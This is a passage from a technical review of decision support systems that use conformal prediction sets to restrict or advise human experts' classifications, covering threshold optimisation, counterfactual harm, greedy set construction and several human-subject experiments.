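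The designer controls this trade-off through the tolerated error rate $\alpha$. Larger values give shorter lists. Straitouri and colleagues look for the value that makes the expert most accurate, instead of fixing $\alpha$ in advance.

### Predicting the expert's choices

The 2022 method predicts how accurate the expert would be at each $\alpha$ before the expert has used the system. It needs the expert's confusion matrix, whose entry $C_{yy'}$ is the probability that the expert, working alone, picks label $y'$ when the truth is $y$. If the set $S$ contains the true label, the method takes the chance of success to be

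$$P(\text{expert picks } y \mid S) = \frac{C_{yy}}{\sum_{y' \in S} C_{yy'}}.$$

The example above applied this rule to the matrix row 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The rule is a form of the multinomial logit model, a standard model of how people choose between options. It assumes that the ratio between the chances of picking two labels does not depend on which other labels are on the list. Psychologists have documented many situations where real choices violate this assumption.

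With $m$ calibration cases, the threshold $\hat q$ can take only $m$ different values, so the search for the best $\alpha$ is finite. For each value, the method forms prediction sets for a second group of labelled cases and averages the expert's predicted chances of success, counting zero when the set omits the true label. It then picks the $\alpha$ with the highest average after allowing for sampling error. If both groups contain 1,200 cases, the expert's accuracy at the chosen $\alpha$ is, with 90% probability, at most 12.5 percentage points below the best achievable. Straitouri and colleagues call their error bound fairly conservative, and in simulations the chosen value came very close to the best one. However, the guarantee holds only if the expert's choices follow the assumed choice model.

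Optimising $\alpha$ also gives up the usual guarantee of marginal coverage, which holds only if the user fixes $\alpha$ independently of the calibration cases. Here the choice of $\alpha$ depends on the calibration set, so a threshold can look good partly because of chance features of that set. Straitouri and colleagues therefore rely on a guarantee specific to the calibration set used. For a given $\alpha$, a large enough calibration set brings the actual coverage within a chosen tolerance of $1-\alpha$ with high probability. The guarantee on the expert's accuracy doesn't use coverage, so the same search works for other ways of building sets.

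All the evidence in the 2022 paper comes from simulated experts. The table shows their accuracy when using the system on artificial tasks with ten labels.

| Expert alone | With a 30% accurate classifier | With a 50% accurate classifier | With a 70% accurate classifier | With a 90% accurate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 58% | 75% | 91% |
| 50% | 55% | 68% | 80% | 93% |
| 70% | 72% | 79% | 87% | 95% |
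| 90% | 90% | 91% | 95% | 98% |

The expert using the system was more accurate than either the expert or the classifier alone in every combination but one. The exception was the 90% accurate expert with the 30% accurate classifier, where accuracy stayed at 90%. Averaged over experts and tasks, the relative increase in accuracy was 48% with ten labels and 69% with a hundred.

A second test simulated an expert using a confusion matrix from recorded human answers for CIFAR-10 images. The expert was 94.7% accurate alone, and the three classifiers were between 92.8% and 96.4% accurate. Requiring the expert to choose from the prediction set raised its accuracy to between 98.7% and 99.0%. With lists of the best fixed length, accuracy reached 96.7% to 98.0%. No person used the system, and the simulated expert drew its answers from the same choice model that the method had used to set $\alpha$.

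The simulation probably overstates the system's performance for another reason. The simulated expert's errors depend only on the true label, so a blurred photograph of a cat is no harder than a clear one. Among images with the same label, the expert's errors are therefore independent of the classifier's, whereas real people and classifiers probably both make more errors on blurred images. Straitouri and colleagues also tested a version of the choice model that distinguishes levels of difficulty.

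In a further test, they weakened the benefit of a shorter list by shifting the expert's probability of choosing the removed labels to the remaining wrong labels. In the earlier example, the expert's chance of success would then stay at 0.7 after the third label is removed. The simulated expert still benefited from the sets on the CIFAR-10 images in the most extreme version of this test, because many sets contained only the true label.

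### Learning the threshold from people's answers

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, used people's actual answers instead of the choice model. Their system tries different thresholds on successive cases and records whether the person gets each case right. Finding the best threshold this way is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an algorithm must find the best of several options while losing as little as possible during the search. If the algorithm learns about each of the $m$ thresholds separately, its expected regret after $t$ of $T$ rounds is at most of order $\sqrt{m\,t \log T}$.

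The faster method relies on an assumption called counterfactual monotonicity, which is that a person who picks the true label from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it. It follows that a person who fails when the true label is available would also have failed with a larger set.

This lets one answer reveal what would have happened under many other thresholds, because conformal sets are nested. Suppose a photograph shows a dog, and the classifier ranks cat first, dog second and bear third. As the threshold loosens, the list grows from cat alone to cat and dog, then to cat, dog and bear, and eventually to every label. The system shows the list of three:

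- If the person answers "dog", the list of cat and dog would also have produced a right answer, and the list with only cat would have produced a wrong one. The results for longer lists remain unknown.
- If the person answers "bear", every longer list would also have produced a wrong answer, as would the list with only cat. Only the result for the list of cat and dog remains unknown.

The algorithm always picks the middle of the thresholds still open, so each answer settles at least half of them. With 120 thresholds, at most seven answers give one result for every threshold. The algorithm repeats this process and discards a threshold once its upper confidence limit falls below the lower limit of another. The bound on expected regret falls to order $\sqrt{t \log m \log T}$. Ignoring constants, the factor that depends on the number of thresholds drops from $\sqrt{120}$, about 11, to $\sqrt{\log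 120}$, about 2.2. The method requires that the true label of each case eventually become known.

No experiment can verify counterfactual monotonicity, because nobody can observe what one person would have answered at the same moment with a different list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez could test only a weaker assumption, interventional monotonicity. It holds if, on average, people are at least as likely to pick the true label from a shorter list as from a longer one that includes all the same labels. In their experiment, people were more accurate with shorter lists except on easy images, where they were almost always right regardless of the list's length.

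An average can still hide individual exceptions. A doctor might recognise eczema only because seeing psoriasis on the list reminds her how the two differ. To test how much such exceptions matter, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez took a growing share of the images and shuffled the right and wrong outcomes among the lists that contained the true label. Even when they shuffled outcomes for every image, the threshold chosen by one version of their algorithm gave accuracy only 3.8% below the best achievable.

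### The experiment with 2,751 participants

The data for these tests came from an experiment that Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez published as ImageNet16H-PS. They recruited 2,751 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and collected 194,407 answers. The task was to classify 1,200 distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories such as chair, boat and dog. They chose a level of distortion at which people sometimes fail. The classifier was 84.8% accurate, and people on their own were 76.0% accurate.

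The researchers set aside 120 images for calibration and computed every prediction set that any threshold could produce. This gave 19,200 pairs of an image and a set, and they collected about ten answers for each. With answers for every possible set, they could calculate accuracy at each threshold directly and replay the learning algorithms on real answers.

In these replays, algorithms that used counterfactual monotonicity had much lower regret than versions that learned about each threshold separately. The best one always tried the threshold with the highest upper confidence limit, although the proven regret bound doesn't cover that algorithm. People were also more accurate with the thresholds the new algorithms found than with the one the 2022 method chose. So the confusion-matrix model, which had looked adequate with simulated experts, was not the best way to predict how real people choose.

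Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez plot accuracy at the best threshold but don't state the number. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) counts the system among those that achieve complementarity, which would put its accuracy above the classifier's 84.8%.

The experiment also compared strict use with lenient use, in which participants could choose "Other" and then pick a label outside the set. Strict use gave higher accuracy across the whole range of competitive thresholds, even though lenient use let participants answer correctly when the set omitted the true label. At very large values of $\alpha$ the difference disappeared because many sets were empty, in which case both versions let participants choose any label.

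Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the advantage of strict use by comparing two counts under lenient use. People rarely found the true label when the set didn't contain it, and they more often gave a wrong answer when it did. This comparison only partly supports the explanation, because the second count includes people who chose a wrong label from inside the set and might have done the same under strict use. Suppose that, in 100 answers, people find the true label outside the set three times and give a wrong answer 15 times when the set contains it. If 13 of those 15 wrong answers came from inside the set, leaving the set lost only two correct answers and gained three. A better test would count how often people left a set that contained the true label. The measured advantage of strict use doesn't depend on this explanation.

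### Professionals and high stakes

It is unclear how far these results apply to professionals. The participants were not specialists, and they were almost nine percentage points less accurate than the classifier. When people must choose from the prediction set, their accuracy can't exceed its coverage unless the system lifts the restriction for some cases, such as those with empty sets. People who are right 76% of the time can therefore benefit from sets that often omit the correct answer. A doctor who is right 95% of the time needs coverage above 95% to benefit, and with an ordinary classifier this may require sets so large that they hardly help. In the simulations, gains also shrink as the expert becomes more accurate.

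The participants also lacked the outside knowledge that a doctor has about her patients. Such knowledge may give her good reason to choose a diagnosis that the model's list leaves out, which strict use does not allow. The result for lenient use therefore does not settle whether she should be free to do so. Testing this would require professionals with their usual access to patients and records.

Hullman and colleagues point out that a prediction set doesn't show how credible each label in it is. With a cut-off of 0.30, the list of melanoma and psoriasis looks the same whether the model gives melanoma a probability of 0.31 or 0.65. They also note that uncertainty can prompt a doctor to gather more evidence before deciding. If the system requires the doctor to choose one label from a list, the doctor can't do this unless "order a biopsy" is one of the options.

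Optimising $\alpha$ for accuracy is also a problem when some errors are much worse than others. Suppose 2% of patients have melanoma, and a certain threshold leaves melanoma off the list for half of them. This can lower overall accuracy by at most one percentage point, so the search will select that threshold if shorter lists raise accuracy on harmless conditions by slightly more than a point. Straitouri and colleagues leave other measures of loss to future work, and Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez say that consequential decisions would also require extending the method to account for fairness.

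Requiring an expert to choose from a prediction set can make the expert wrong in cases they would have gotten right alone, even when accuracy rises on average. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, develop a way to limit how often this happens. They urge caution about relying on the assumption of counterfactual monotonicity to estimate such harm in high-stakes settings, because nobody can verify it.

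Straitouri and colleagues also cite a study of a Google tool that offers sets of possible skin conditions. Physicians and nurses who used it improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. This suggests that shortlists can help clinicians, but Straitouri and colleagues don't say that the tool required clinicians to choose from the list.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for studies with domain experts such as doctors, but note that these would be expensive, since their own experiment cost £7,150 even without specialists. Their method also assumes that new cases come from the same population as the calibration cases and that the calibration labels are correct. Both assumptions are easier to meet with photographs of chairs and dogs than in medicine, where patient populations change and diagnoses can be disputed.

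### Later tests

Some later work on classification has gone back to simulated experts. For instance, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) uses them to compare conformal sets with sets built in other ways. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) extends strict use to several experts, each of whom has to choose from the set. The method needs a separate confusion matrix for each expert, estimating how likely that expert is to pick each label given the true label.

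The 2025 study by Straitouri and colleagues tested strict use with real people on a different kind of task, where each decision changes the situation for the next one. The 1,600 participants, recruited through Prolific, each played ten rounds of a wildfire game on a map of 100 tiles. At each step, the player puts out the fire on one burning tile, and the fire then spreads at random to neighbouring tiles. The final score is the number of healthy tiles left.

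An AI agent, a neural network trained to estimate the long-run value of each action, rates every burning tile. The system scales the ratings to between 0 and 1 and lets the player choose only among tiles rated within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If four tiles have ratings of 1, 0.93, 0.6 and 0, then with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the player can choose between the first two. With $\varepsilon = 0$ the player carries out the agent's choice, and with $\varepsilon = 1$ the player can choose any burning tile.

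In practice, the system also adds a small random amount to every rating except the best. The probability of producing each list then changes gradually with $\varepsilon$, so results at one value help predict results at nearby values. The researchers used this property to design a search that starts with wide ranges of $\varepsilon$ and subdivides only the promising ones. On the data from the experiment, it found the best value more efficiently than a search that spread its trials evenly.

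At the best $\varepsilon$, supported players' average reward was 29.65% higher than that of players without support and 2.31% higher than that of the agent alone. The reward is roughly minus the number of tiles lost, so supported players lost about 30% fewer tiles than unsupported players and about 2% fewer than the agent. The agent alone therefore lost about 28% fewer tiles than unsupported players. The system achieved complementarity, but the players' own judgement contributed only a small part of the gain.

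Values of $\varepsilon$ between 0.08 and 0.12 worked well. At these values, the system usually allowed only tiles that the agent rated almost as highly as its first choice. The advantage over the agent was statistically significant (p = 0.01). Choosing the best setting and measuring its performance on the same data tends to exaggerate the advantage somewhat, although the researchers report complementarity at several values of $\varepsilon$. They caution that they tested only one toy game and that their system used the same $\varepsilon$ in every situation. A system that gave players more freedom where the agent's ratings were unreliable might do better.

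*Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling when people receive help while leaving them free to choose any answer. The method estimates a person's chance of error with and without additional information, such as a model's prediction. If the information would lower the chance of error from 0.30 to 0.20 on one case but raise it from 0.10 to 0.15 on another, the method shows it only on the first. When the number of disclosures is limited, the method picks the cases with the largest expected benefit.

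On benchmark data that included the same collection of distorted photographs, this selective approach did better than always or never showing the information. In two experiments with people, letting the method decide when to show information worked better than letting participants decide, but only on some tasks. Giacchetta and colleagues suggest that participants followed a model's prediction less often when it appeared automatically than when they had asked for it. Strict use avoids this problem because people can't ignore the list.

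## Building better sets and limiting the harm of restriction

When experts must choose from a prediction set, their accuracy depends heavily on which labels it contains. A conformal set always consists of the classifier's most probable labels, and the threshold only determines how many it includes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* shows that a different selection can be better, because the best set also depends on which labels the expert confuses.

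### Why the most probable labels can make a bad list

Suppose a well-calibrated classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.5 for psoriasis, 0.3 for eczema and 0.2 for melanoma. The doctor always recognises melanoma and never mistakes the other two for it, but she can't tell psoriasis from eczema and picks between them at random.

| List | Chance of a correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Psoriasis | 0.50 |
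| Psoriasis, eczema | 0.40 |
| Psoriasis, eczema, melanoma | 0.60 |
| Psoriasis, melanoma | 0.70 |

A conformal method that ranks labels by probability can produce only the first three lists. It can't produce the best list, which skips the second-ranked label. Without eczema on the list, the doctor no longer has to guess, and she gets every case of psoriasis and melanoma right but every case of eczema wrong.

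To find such lists, a system needs to predict the expert's accuracy for any set $S$. The paper uses the same choice model as the 2022 work on strict use, with the expert's confusion matrix $C$:

$$\hat g(S) = \sum_{y \in S} f(x)_y \, \frac{C_{yy}}{\sum_{y' \in S} C_{yy'}}.$$

The expert's expected accuracy with a given set is the sum, over the labels in the set, of each label's probability times the expert's chance of picking it when it is the true one. A computer can evaluate all 65,536 possible sets when there are 16 labels, but with 50 labels there are about $10^{15}$.

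No fast method can find the best set in every case unless P = NP, which most theorists believe is false. The proof starts from the known hard problem of finding the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to one another. Each point becomes a label, all labels are equally probable, and the expert confuses two labels only if no line connects their points. The largest group of labels that the expert never confuses with one another is then a best set.

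Even approximate solutions are hard to find. With $L$ labels, showing only the classifier's first choice achieves at least $1/L$ of the best possible accuracy, because no set can be more accurate than the sum of its labels' probabilities. The paper proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee much better (formally, an approximation factor of $L^{1-\epsilon}$ for any $\epsilon > 0$), again unless P = NP. But this result covers the worst case, and real experts' confusions may be much easier to handle.

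### A greedy search

The paper's practical method is a greedy algorithm:

1. Rank the labels by the classifier's probability.
2. For each $k$ from 1 to $L$, consider only the top $k$ labels. Start with an empty list and keep adding the label that gives the highest predicted accuracy, until all $k$ are on it.
3. Return the list with the highest predicted accuracy at any step.

In the example, the round with all three labels starts with psoriasis (0.50), adds melanoma (0.70) and then adds eczema (0.60), so the algorithm returns psoriasis and melanoma.

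Round $k$ always ends with the top $k$ labels, which form the conformal set of that size. The algorithm therefore returns a list whose predicted accuracy is at least as high as any conformal set's based on the same ranking. This guarantee holds for real experts only as far as the classifier's probabilities and the choice model are right. The method also has no coverage guarantee.

The greedy algorithm can miss the best set because it always adds the most probable label first. In the paper's example of a bad conformal set, three labels have probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. When the top label is correct, the expert guesses at random among all three. When another label is correct, the expert picks it 60% of the time and wrongly picks the top label 40% of the time. Leaving out the top label gives an accuracy of 0.60. The greedy algorithm can't drop that label and ends up with all three, for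 an accuracy of 0.49, the same as the best conformal set.

In simulations with ten labels, though, the greedy algorithm did as well as an exhaustive search. It beat the best of four conformal methods by 0.9 to 4.8 percentage points in all 16 combinations of expert and classifier. With 50 labels, the gain reached 9.6 points. In the one setting the researchers examined closely, the greedy lists were longer overall but two to three times less likely to contain both the true label and the label that the expert most often mistakes for it.

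Coverage was a poor guide to accuracy. With a classifier that was 30% accurate and the best of the simulated experts, ordinary conformal sets contained the correct label 63.7% of the time and led to 34.0% accuracy. Greedy lists contained it 50.2% of the time but led to 36.4% accuracy.

The gains were smaller for an expert simulated from people's recorded answers to distorted photographs in 16 categories:

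| Distortion level | Expert alone | Classifier alone | Best conformal sets | Greedy lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 95 | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| 110 | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| 125 | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between random splits of the data, which was a little under one point. The test also favoured the greedy algorithm, because the simulated expert followed exactly the choice model that the algorithm used. When the researchers compared this model with the answers in ImageNet16H-PS, it tended to overestimate how accurate real people were with conformal sets. That error could easily cancel a gain of half a point. ImageNet16H-PS can't be used to test whether the gain holds for real people, because its participants never saw a list that skipped a higher-ranked label.

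### Counting the answers that restriction spoils

The list of psoriasis and melanoma gives the doctor a net gain in accuracy, from 0.60 to 0.70. With it, she correctly diagnoses the half of the psoriasis cases that she would otherwise have got wrong, which make up 25% of all cases like this one. But she misdiagnoses the half of the eczema cases that she would have got right, which make up 15%. In their 2024 paper on counterfactual harm, Straitouri and colleagues aim to limit such losses, however large the gains.

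Let $m$ be the expert's answer when working alone, and let $m_\lambda$ be the answer that the same expert would have given on the same case with a list built at threshold $\lambda$. The average counterfactual harm is

$$H(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\; \mathbb{1}[m = y] - \mathbb{1}[m_\lambda = y]\}\big].$$

The term in brackets is 1 if the expert is right when working alone but would have been wrong with the list, and 0 otherwise. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives a list with only the top label, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the full list, which is the same as working alone.

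The definition uses a structural causal model in which the expert's answer depends on the expert's characteristics, the case and the list, and only the list changes. Because the definition starts from answers that experts give alone, a hospital can estimate the harm before it exposes any patient to the system. An earlier definition by Richens and colleagues started from answers given with the system, so the hospital would have to deploy the system first.

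Estimating $H$ requires an assumption, and counterfactual monotonicity, which the faster threshold search also relies on, makes the calculation simple. Under this assumption, an expert who picks the true label from the full list would also pick it from any shorter list that includes it. If the shorter list omits the true label, an expert under strict use cannot choose it. Harm therefore occurs exactly when the expert is right when working alone and the set omits the true label, and the hospital can count these cases in its records.

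Interventional monotonicity, the weaker version that applies only on average, gives just a range for the harm. Suppose that 100 cases divide as follows:

| | List includes the truth | List omits the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right alone | 75 | 2 |
| Expert wrong alone | 21 | 2 |

Under counterfactual monotonicity, the harm is 2%. Under the weaker assumption, it is at least 2% and could be higher, because some experts might be right alone but wrong with a list that includes the truth, as long as others improve enough to compensate. Experts working alone get 21 of the 96 cases in the left column wrong, so with the list they get at most 21 wrong on average. At worst, they would have got all 21 right alone, and adding these to the 2% gives an upper limit of 23%.

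That upper limit is often too loose to be useful. For one classifier in the experiments, it was about 23% at every threshold, including the one that leaves every label on the list, where the true harm is zero because the system changes nothing.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from omissions of the true label to any bounded loss that never increases as the set grows. Under counterfactual monotonicity, harm is such a loss. The designer collects $n$ calibration cases with the true label and the expert's own answer, computes the share $\hat H_n(\lambda)$ on which the expert was right and the list would have omitted the truth, and finds the smallest $\lambda$ that satisfies

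$$\frac{n \hat H_n(\lambda) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha.$$

The added 1 counts the next case as harmful. With 199 calibration cases and a limit of 5%, the list may turn at most nine of the expert's right answers into wrong ones, because $(9+1)/200 = 0.05$. With a limit of 1%, it may do so only once. If new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, the expected harm stays within the limit. Longer lists can only reduce this harm, so the designer can pick the most accurate threshold among those that give lists at least as long.

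An ordinary 95% coverage guarantee would also keep harm below 5% under the same assumption, because a list can cause harm only when it omits the correct answer. Risk control allows shorter lists because it does not count omissions in cases the expert would have got wrong anyway.

With only the weaker assumption, the method has to control both parts of the upper limit, which move in opposite directions as the lists grow. Longer lists omit fewer correct answers that the expert knew, but include more that the expert would have missed alone. The designer divides $\alpha$ between the two parts and gets a range of acceptable thresholds, which may be empty.

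Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on the distorted photographs with five classifiers and 50 random splits of the data. Every threshold below 1 caused some harm. At distortion level 110, the most accurate thresholds caused slightly more harm than a 1% limit allows. The method often excluded these borderline thresholds because the calibration sets were small, and it included them more often when the calibration sets were larger. On the easier photographs, improving accuracy hardly conflicted with limiting harm.

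These accuracy figures come from the choice model, but real participants' answers with one of the classifiers showed the same pattern. The harm also looks small compared with the benefit. In the table of greedy results, for the same photographs and one of the same classifiers, accuracy with the best conformal sets is about 15 points higher than that of people alone. The harm might not be relatively small in a clinic, where the expert is right more often without help, so there are more right answers that restriction could turn into errors. The definition of harm also counts all errors equally.

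### Starting from the expert's own list

A system can avoid discarding what the expert knows by asking the expert first. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, have the expert propose a set of labels $H(x)$, which a model then shortens or extends to produce a joint set $C(x)$. The joint set should be as small as possible on average while meeting two conditions:

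$$P\big(Y \notin C(X) \mid Y \in H(X)\big) \le \varepsilon, \qquad P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid Y \notin H(X)\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The model may drop at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the true labels that the expert included, and must recover at least a share $1 - \delta$ of those that the expert missed. Noorani and colleagues call it counterfactual harm when the joint set drops a true label that the expert had included, whatever the final decision. Straitouri and colleagues instead define harm as a wrong final answer.

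The optimal joint set applies two cut-offs to the same score, $1 - p(y \mid x)$. It keeps a label that the expert proposed if the label's score is at most $b$, and adds any other label whose score is at most $a$. Including the most probable labels achieves a required rate with the fewest labels, and each group has its own cut-off because each condition concerns a separate group.

The ambiguous photograph has probabilities of 0.55 for melanoma, 0.35 for psoriasis and 0.10 for eczema. With $b = 0.8$ and $a = 0.5$, the model keeps a label the doctor proposed if its probability is at least 0.20, and adds any other label if its probability is at least 0.50. If the doctor proposes psoriasis and eczema, the model keeps psoriasis, drops eczema and adds melanoma. If she proposes only melanoma, the joint set is melanoma alone.

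The method sets the cut-offs by dividing the calibration cases by whether the expert's list contained the truth and applying the usual conformal calculation to each group. Both conditions then hold for new exchangeable cases. With a good expert, there are few misses from which to set $a$. If the expert's lists contain the truth 96% of the time, 500 calibration cases include only about 20 misses.

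Experts may also change what they propose once they know that a model will revise it. This breaks exchangeability, so an online version adjusts one cut-off after every case. If the expert's list contained the truth, $b$ rises by $\eta(1 - \varepsilon)$ when the joint set omitted the truth and falls by $\eta\varepsilon$ otherwise. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, an omission raises $b$ by 0.095 and each success lowers it by 0.005, so one omission balances 19 successes. The same kind of rule adjusts the cut-off $a$ when the expert missed the truth. Over a long run, both error rates approach their targets, no matter how the cases or the expert's habits change.

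The tests compared joint sets with a model's conformal sets at about the same coverage. Each cell in the table gives the coverage and the average number of labels.

| Task | Expert's list | Model's conformal set | Joint set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (level 125), one label proposed | 72.5%, 1.00 | 88.3%, 1.48 | 88.2%, 1.36 |
| Photographs (level 125), two labels proposed | 80.1%, 2.00 | 90.7%, 1.65 | 90.2%, 1.49 |
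| Diagnosis with GPT-5, one label proposed | 71%, 1.00 | 91%, 1.76 | 91%, 1.59 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4o, one label proposed | 71%, 1.00 | 88%, 4.64 | 90%, 2.84 |

The joint sets were shorter each time, and the expert's contribution mattered most with GPT-4o, the older and weaker of the two language models. For the photographs, the settings were to keep 95% of the truths that the expert had and recover 70% of the rest. (The paper's table lists the second setting as $\delta = 0.70$, but the coverage fits a recovery rate of 70%, since $0.95 \times 0.725 + 0.70 \times 0.275 = 0.88$.)

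No expert proposed a list for these tests. The lists for the photographs contained the labels that several annotators had chosen most often, and the diagnostic lists came with synthetic patient records from a rule-based program. The tests also measured only coverage and set size, and the greedy results show that higher coverage doesn't always lead to more accurate choices.

### Several rounds of conversation

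*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to conversations. In each round, the person proposes a set and writes a message, and the model replies with its own set and message. The person decides when to stop, and the true answer becomes known afterwards. Because the model's replies influence what the person proposes next, past records can't serve as a calibration set, so the method has to learn online.

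"What the person had right" can also mean several things in a conversation. The user chooses a rule, for example that the truth was in the person's latest set, in the last two sets, or in any set so far. A violation occurs if the rule is met in some round and the model's set omits the truth. A second rule defines when the model should have supplied a truth that the person lacked, such as in the final round.

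After each conversation, the system raises the relevant cut-off if there was a violation and lowers it slightly if there wasn't. Noorani and colleagues prove that after $T$ conversations each violation rate exceeds its target by at most $(1+\eta)/(\eta T)$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and 1,000 conversations, that is 1.1 percentage points. This bound holds however people behave. But the rates are averages over all conversations, including those where the rule never applies. If people have the truth in half of their conversations, the model can omit it in a tenth of those and still meet a 5% target.

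The researchers tested the method on 50 Prolific participants for 20 trials each. Participants saw a cluttered image for one second and guessed how many shapes of a certain kind it contained, giving a range of three consecutive numbers. An assistant based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been given a noisy version of the image, then showed its own set. Participants saw the image again for half a second and revised their range, saw the assistant's updated set, and gave a final range.

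With the strictest version of the assistant, participants whose first range contained the right number abandoned that number in 5.1% of trials when the assistant's sets respected the harm rule and in 35.3% when the sets violated it. With another version, participants who had missed the right number ended up with it in 35.8% of trials when the assistant supplied it and in 6.4% when the assistant didn't. These comparisons exaggerate the assistant's influence if the assistant made more errors on harder images, where people might have changed their minds anyway.

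The comparison between the three versions is more reliable because the researchers assigned participants to them at random. Raising the harm target from 5% to 30% made people abandon right answers more often, and raising the target for missed recoveries from 50% to 70% made them correct fewer wrong ones. With about 17 people per version, the size of these effects is uncertain. Every participant had an assistant, so the comparison can't show how much of the recovery came from looking at the image a second time.

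## Showing prediction sets as advice

Under lenient use, a prediction set is only advice, and the expert has to judge when to follow it. Cresswell and colleagues ran a randomised trial to test whether such advice helps people, and pre-registered their planned comparisons before collecting data.

### Three tasks and three kinds of help

None of the tasks needed specialist knowledge:

- Objects: name the object in a photograph taken from an awkward angle and shown for 0.22 seconds, with 20 possible labels.
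- Emotions: pick the emotion in a comment from the website Reddit, with ten possible labels such as gratitude and annoyance.
- Names: say what kind of thing a highlighted name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to, with 20 possible labels such as athlete and political party.

Each task had three groups of 50 people, recruited through Prolific. One group had no help, one saw the model's three most probable labels, and one saw a conformal set. Everyone could choose any label, including one not on their list. The two groups with help knew how often their lists contained the right answer, but they didn't see the model's scores or its ranking of the labels. After 20 practice trials, each person classified 100 photographs or 50 texts, learned the correct answer after each one, and earned a bonus for accuracy.

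For a fair comparison, both kinds of list had to contain the correct label about equally often. The researchers measured how often the top three labels missed the correct one on the calibration set and used that rate as $\alpha$ for the conformal sets. On the emotions task the rate was 8.5%. In the test data, the top three labels contained the correct one 94.4% of the time. The conformal sets were shorter, averaging 2.49 labels, but contained it slightly less often, at 91.8%.

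The table gives the effect on accuracy as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' average accuracies divided by the typical spread among people within a group. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of help were equally good.

| Comparison | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top three labels against no help | 0.3 (p = 0.1) | 0.8 (p = 0.00005) | 0.6 (p = 0.003) |
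| Conformal sets against no help | 0.8 (p = 0.00005) | 1.0 (p < 0.00001) | 1.0 (p < 0.00001) |
| Conformal sets against top three labels | 0.5 (p = 0.01) | 0.4 (p = 0.02) | 0.7 (p = 0.0008) |

On the emotions task, people were 59.1% accurate with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three labels, so $d = 0.4$ corresponds to 3.7 percentage points. The tests were one-sided, but even if doubled, the p-values for the advantage over the top three labels would be below 0.05 on every task. The researchers made two changes to the registered plan. They replaced one dataset, which turned out to contain many non-English sentences, and they used a simpler statistical test.

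The sets had no consistent effect on speed. They clearly saved time only on the names task ($d = 0.9$ against both other groups). On the emotions task, people without help were the fastest on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that reading a list takes effort, which can cancel out the time saved by having fewer labels to consider.

### Sets with a single label

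Conformal sets helped most when they contained only one label. Two follow-up experiments with new participants are consistent with this. In the first, a less well-tuned procedure gave sets for the emotions task that averaged 2.77 labels instead of 2.49, and people's accuracy was 56.9% instead of 59.1%. People did about equally well with either procedure when the sets were the same size, but the less well-tuned one produced fewer single-label sets. The second experiment used a weaker model for the objects task, with 61.1% accuracy instead of 83.3%. This model also produced fewer single-label sets, and people benefited less from the advice.

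A set with one label gives the model's answer and implies that the model is confident. The trial didn't include a simpler system that shows the model's first choice when its confidence is high and nothing otherwise, as in selective classification. Longer sets also tended to help, but the comparison with top-three lists can't show how much they contributed, because conformal sets are both shorter on average and more informative about the model's uncertainty.

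People nearly always chose a label from the conformal set, doing so in 95% of trials on objects, 92% on emotions and 99% on names, compared with stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. With the top three labels, the figures were 97%, 94% and 99%. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying the size of the sets may help people better judge when to trust them, but the close match between how often people chose from the sets and the stated coverage is weak evidence for this. If people reject 5% of the sets at random, most of the sets they reject will contain the right answer. Good judgement would mean rejecting mainly the sets that omit it, and the overall percentages don't show whether people did this.

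### When the model does better by itself

On two of the three tasks, the model's first choice was more accurate than people with any kind of help. The model got 67.2% of the emotions right, 8 percentage points more than people with conformal sets, and 91.1% of the names. The sets made people better at these tasks but didn't achieve complementarity. An organisation interested only in accuracy would have done better to use the model's answers.

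The objects task did show complementarity. People without help were already more accurate than the model, and conformal sets raised their accuracy further.

On the emotions task, the sets contained the right label 91.8% of the time, but people chose it only 59.1% of the time. So in at least 32.7% of trials, they gave a wrong answer even though the right one was in the set. Always picking the model's top-ranked label would have been more accurate, but the display didn't show which label that was.

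The models for emotions and names had also trained on other examples from the same datasets, so they could learn how the annotators used each label. The participants had 20 practice trials and feedback during the test. The model for objects had no training on its dataset. These differences make it less surprising that the model outperformed the participants on two of the three tasks, though three tasks are too few to establish the cause. Hullman and colleagues cite a long line of research in which statistical models tend to predict better than people who have no information beyond what the model has. They conclude that automation should give the best decisions in such settings, although liability may still require a human to decide. For an organisation that has to keep a human in charge, the comparison with unaided people matters more than the comparison with the model.

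### Ordinary and distorted images

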